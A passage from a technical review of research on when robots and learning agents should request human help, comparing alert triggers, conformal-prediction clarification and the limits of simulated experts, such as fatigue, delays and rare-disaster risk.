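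The simulation compared the policy with three other triggers. The first used fixed thresholds and sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The second requested help when predicted progress was low without help and high enough with it. The third, LinUCB, estimates the immediate reward of each action and does not plan ahead. The simulated helpers imitated novices and experts from an earlier study with 27 people.

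| Trigger | Area explored, expert helpers | Area explored, novice helpers | Recovery time, expert helpers | Recovery time, novice helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199 m² | 190 m² | 71 s | 101 s |
| Two predictions | 219 m² | 205 m² | 44 s | 64 s |
| LinUCB | 224 m² | 206 m² | 39 s | 57 s |
| Learned policy | 232 m² | 217 m² | 29 s | 41 s |

Without the two predictions, the learned policy explored 220 and 199 square metres, less than LinUCB in both cases. Planning ahead alone therefore did not improve exploration, and the predictions mattered at least as much.

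In the physical study, each of the 20 supervisors completed three ten-minute sessions with a Spot robot, in random order. In every session, they could step in at any time.

| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
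| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The differences in area, number of alerts and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in recovery time was not. Participants did not trust the robot significantly more with either kind of alert.

Jiang and colleagues also report that the robot explored 73 square metres per alert with the learned policy and 50 with fixed thresholds. This measure favours any policy that sends few alerts. The robot would score 569 if it sent one useless alert and explored the same area as it did without alerts.

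Participants valued the alerts as reminders to look at the robot while they were busy checking the objects it had detected. Alerts at regular intervals might have partly done the same. The learned policy sent an alert about every 56 seconds, so a fourth session with alerts exactly 56 seconds apart would have shown how much the policy's timing contributed. The study also did not count collisions or damage, and it measured return at only one query rate for each trigger.

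### Questions, corrections and constant watching

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested a real robot arm that can ask a question or request physical help. The arm learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Part of its uncertainty is about what the user wants, which is hidden from it. For example, the instruction "move the cup to a bin" does not specify which bin.

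The robot generates ten possible action sequences and predicts their outcomes. A language model that can interpret images then estimates the probability that each distinct outcome is what the user wants, with "none of these" as an extra option. Because such estimates are often overconfident, the researchers calibrate them with a method called conformal prediction:

1. They collect 80 example tasks, mark the correct options in each, and record the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option.
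2. They choose a cut-off low enough that, in about 85% of the tasks, every correct option is at or above it.
3. On a new task, the robot keeps every option at or above the cut-off.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of these" remains, it asks a person to take control, and later learns from the corrections.

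The remaining options include every correct one with a probability of at least 85%. The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes are accurate and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the 80 examples, so it does not cover unfamiliar surroundings. It also counts all errors equally, whether the robot puts a clean cup in the wrong bin or breaks it.

Across 40 trials per task, people intervened at 6% of steps when the robot moved a cup and 5% when it inserted a block. The rates were 16% and 26% when the robot asked for help because an ensemble of networks disagreed, and 10% and 6% when a person watched and stepped in whenever they chose. These rates understate how demanding constant supervision is, because they count a question as a single step and leave out the effort of watching.

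Some researchers judge a trigger by whether it fires when a person would step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports a mismatch between those moments and an agent's uncertainty estimates in simulated driving. One such moment came when the car in front suddenly turned right. But Danesh and colleagues argue that people find it hard to judge exactly when an AI agent needs help. Jiang and colleagues avoided relying on that judgement by replaying the same situation with and without help.

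### The experiments side by side

The table lists the main experiments on when to ask, starting with those that involve hidden state. "Both" means the agent could ask while learning and while in use.

| Study | Hidden state | Problem | Expert | Help available | Compared with | Harm counted separately from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaulmes and colleagues | Yes | Up to 362 states | Program | Training | Other triggers | No |
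| Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2012) | Yes | Up to 26 states | Program | Training | Learning without queries | No |
| Doshi and Roy | Yes | 10 states | 4 people | Both | Nothing | Wrong destinations |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Yes | Two rooms | Simulated people | Both | Never asking | No |
| Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) | Yes | Chase, rock sampling | Program | Deployment | Never asking, fixed trust | No |
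| Monteiro and colleagues, *ASK in the Dark* | Yes | Two mazes, a card game | Language model | Deployment | Never and always asking | No |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Yes | Simulated junctions | Program | Training | No expert | Failures after training |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Simulated tunnels, real robot | Simulated people, 20 people | Deployment | Other triggers, no alerts | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | User's wishes | Simulated and real robot arms | People | Deployment | Ensemble, constant watching | No |
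| Nanavati and colleagues | Person's helpfulness | Virtual office | 100 people | Deployment | Simpler model of people | No |
| Singi and colleagues | One map of three | Small grids | Program | Deployment | Agent trained with a query penalty | No |
| Danesh and colleagues | Some tasks | 19 environments | Programs | Deployment | Random, never and always asking | No |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Pong only | Small grid, Pong | Program | Training | Random advice, no advice | No |
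| Joshi and colleagues | No | 8 states to patient records | Simulated and recorded | Deployment | Expert alone, policy alone | No |
| Muraleedharan and Anamika J H | No | Simulated robot arm | Simulated | Training | Random, never and always asking | No |
| Xie and colleagues | No | Four simulated tasks | Simulated | Training | Earlier reset methods | Resets during training |

Only three of these studies compared their trigger with asking the expert at random. None compared it with asking at regular intervals, although Haklidir's experiment showed that a fixed schedule can beat an uncertainty measure.

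Most of these tests also don't measure harm during learning. Abouelazm and colleagues designed their driving system to make exploration safer, but they report failure rates only for fully trained agents on new junctions. Their results support the claim that advice can produce a better driver, but don't show whether the car crashed less while learning. The resets that Xie and colleagues counted are a closer measure of harm during learning, because the agent requested one whenever it judged that it could not recover.

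### Tired experts, late answers and rare disasters

Most of the simulated experts answer every question immediately, no matter how many they have already answered. Danesh and colleagues list the fixed query cost and the absence of human biases among the limitations of their benchmark.

People sometimes refuse to help, so a test with a simulated expert who always agrees cannot show whether an agent would handle refusals well. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how likely a person is to help. After two refusals in a row, its estimate fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.

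People also give wrong or unhelpful answers. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, asking is worthwhile when the robot's own diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. If the person always answered correctly, that threshold would be 70%, so a test with a perfect expert would make asking look worthwhile in more cases than it is.

Fatigue is harder to simulate, because the agent's own questions help to cause it. Asmar and Kochenderfer allowed one question per chase and lowered their adviser's reliability in stages, on a fixed schedule that did not depend on how often the agent asked. As the advice got worse, even the agents that adjusted their trust did worse than an agent that never asked. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, people dealt with 10.7 alerts in ten minutes. The same rate would produce more than 500 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and a ten-minute session cannot show how many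 a tired supervisor would answer.

Delays in getting help matter most when danger develops quickly. With the learned policy, the Spot robot took an average of 11 seconds after an alert to start exploring well again. A robot that is stuck can usually wait that long, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 150 metres in that time. If an agent asks for help one step before a crash and the answer takes two steps, the help comes too late, a failure that tests with instant answers would miss. Researchers could test for this in a simulator by delaying each answer by a set number of steps.

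Measuring the risk of rare disasters takes far more sessions than any of the studies with people could run. If 20 sessions pass without an accident, the true risk could still be as high as 14% per session, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 40 such sessions, the upper limit is about 7%. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 sessions without an accident, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. A simulator can run that many, but it produces only the kinds of disaster that its designers built into it.
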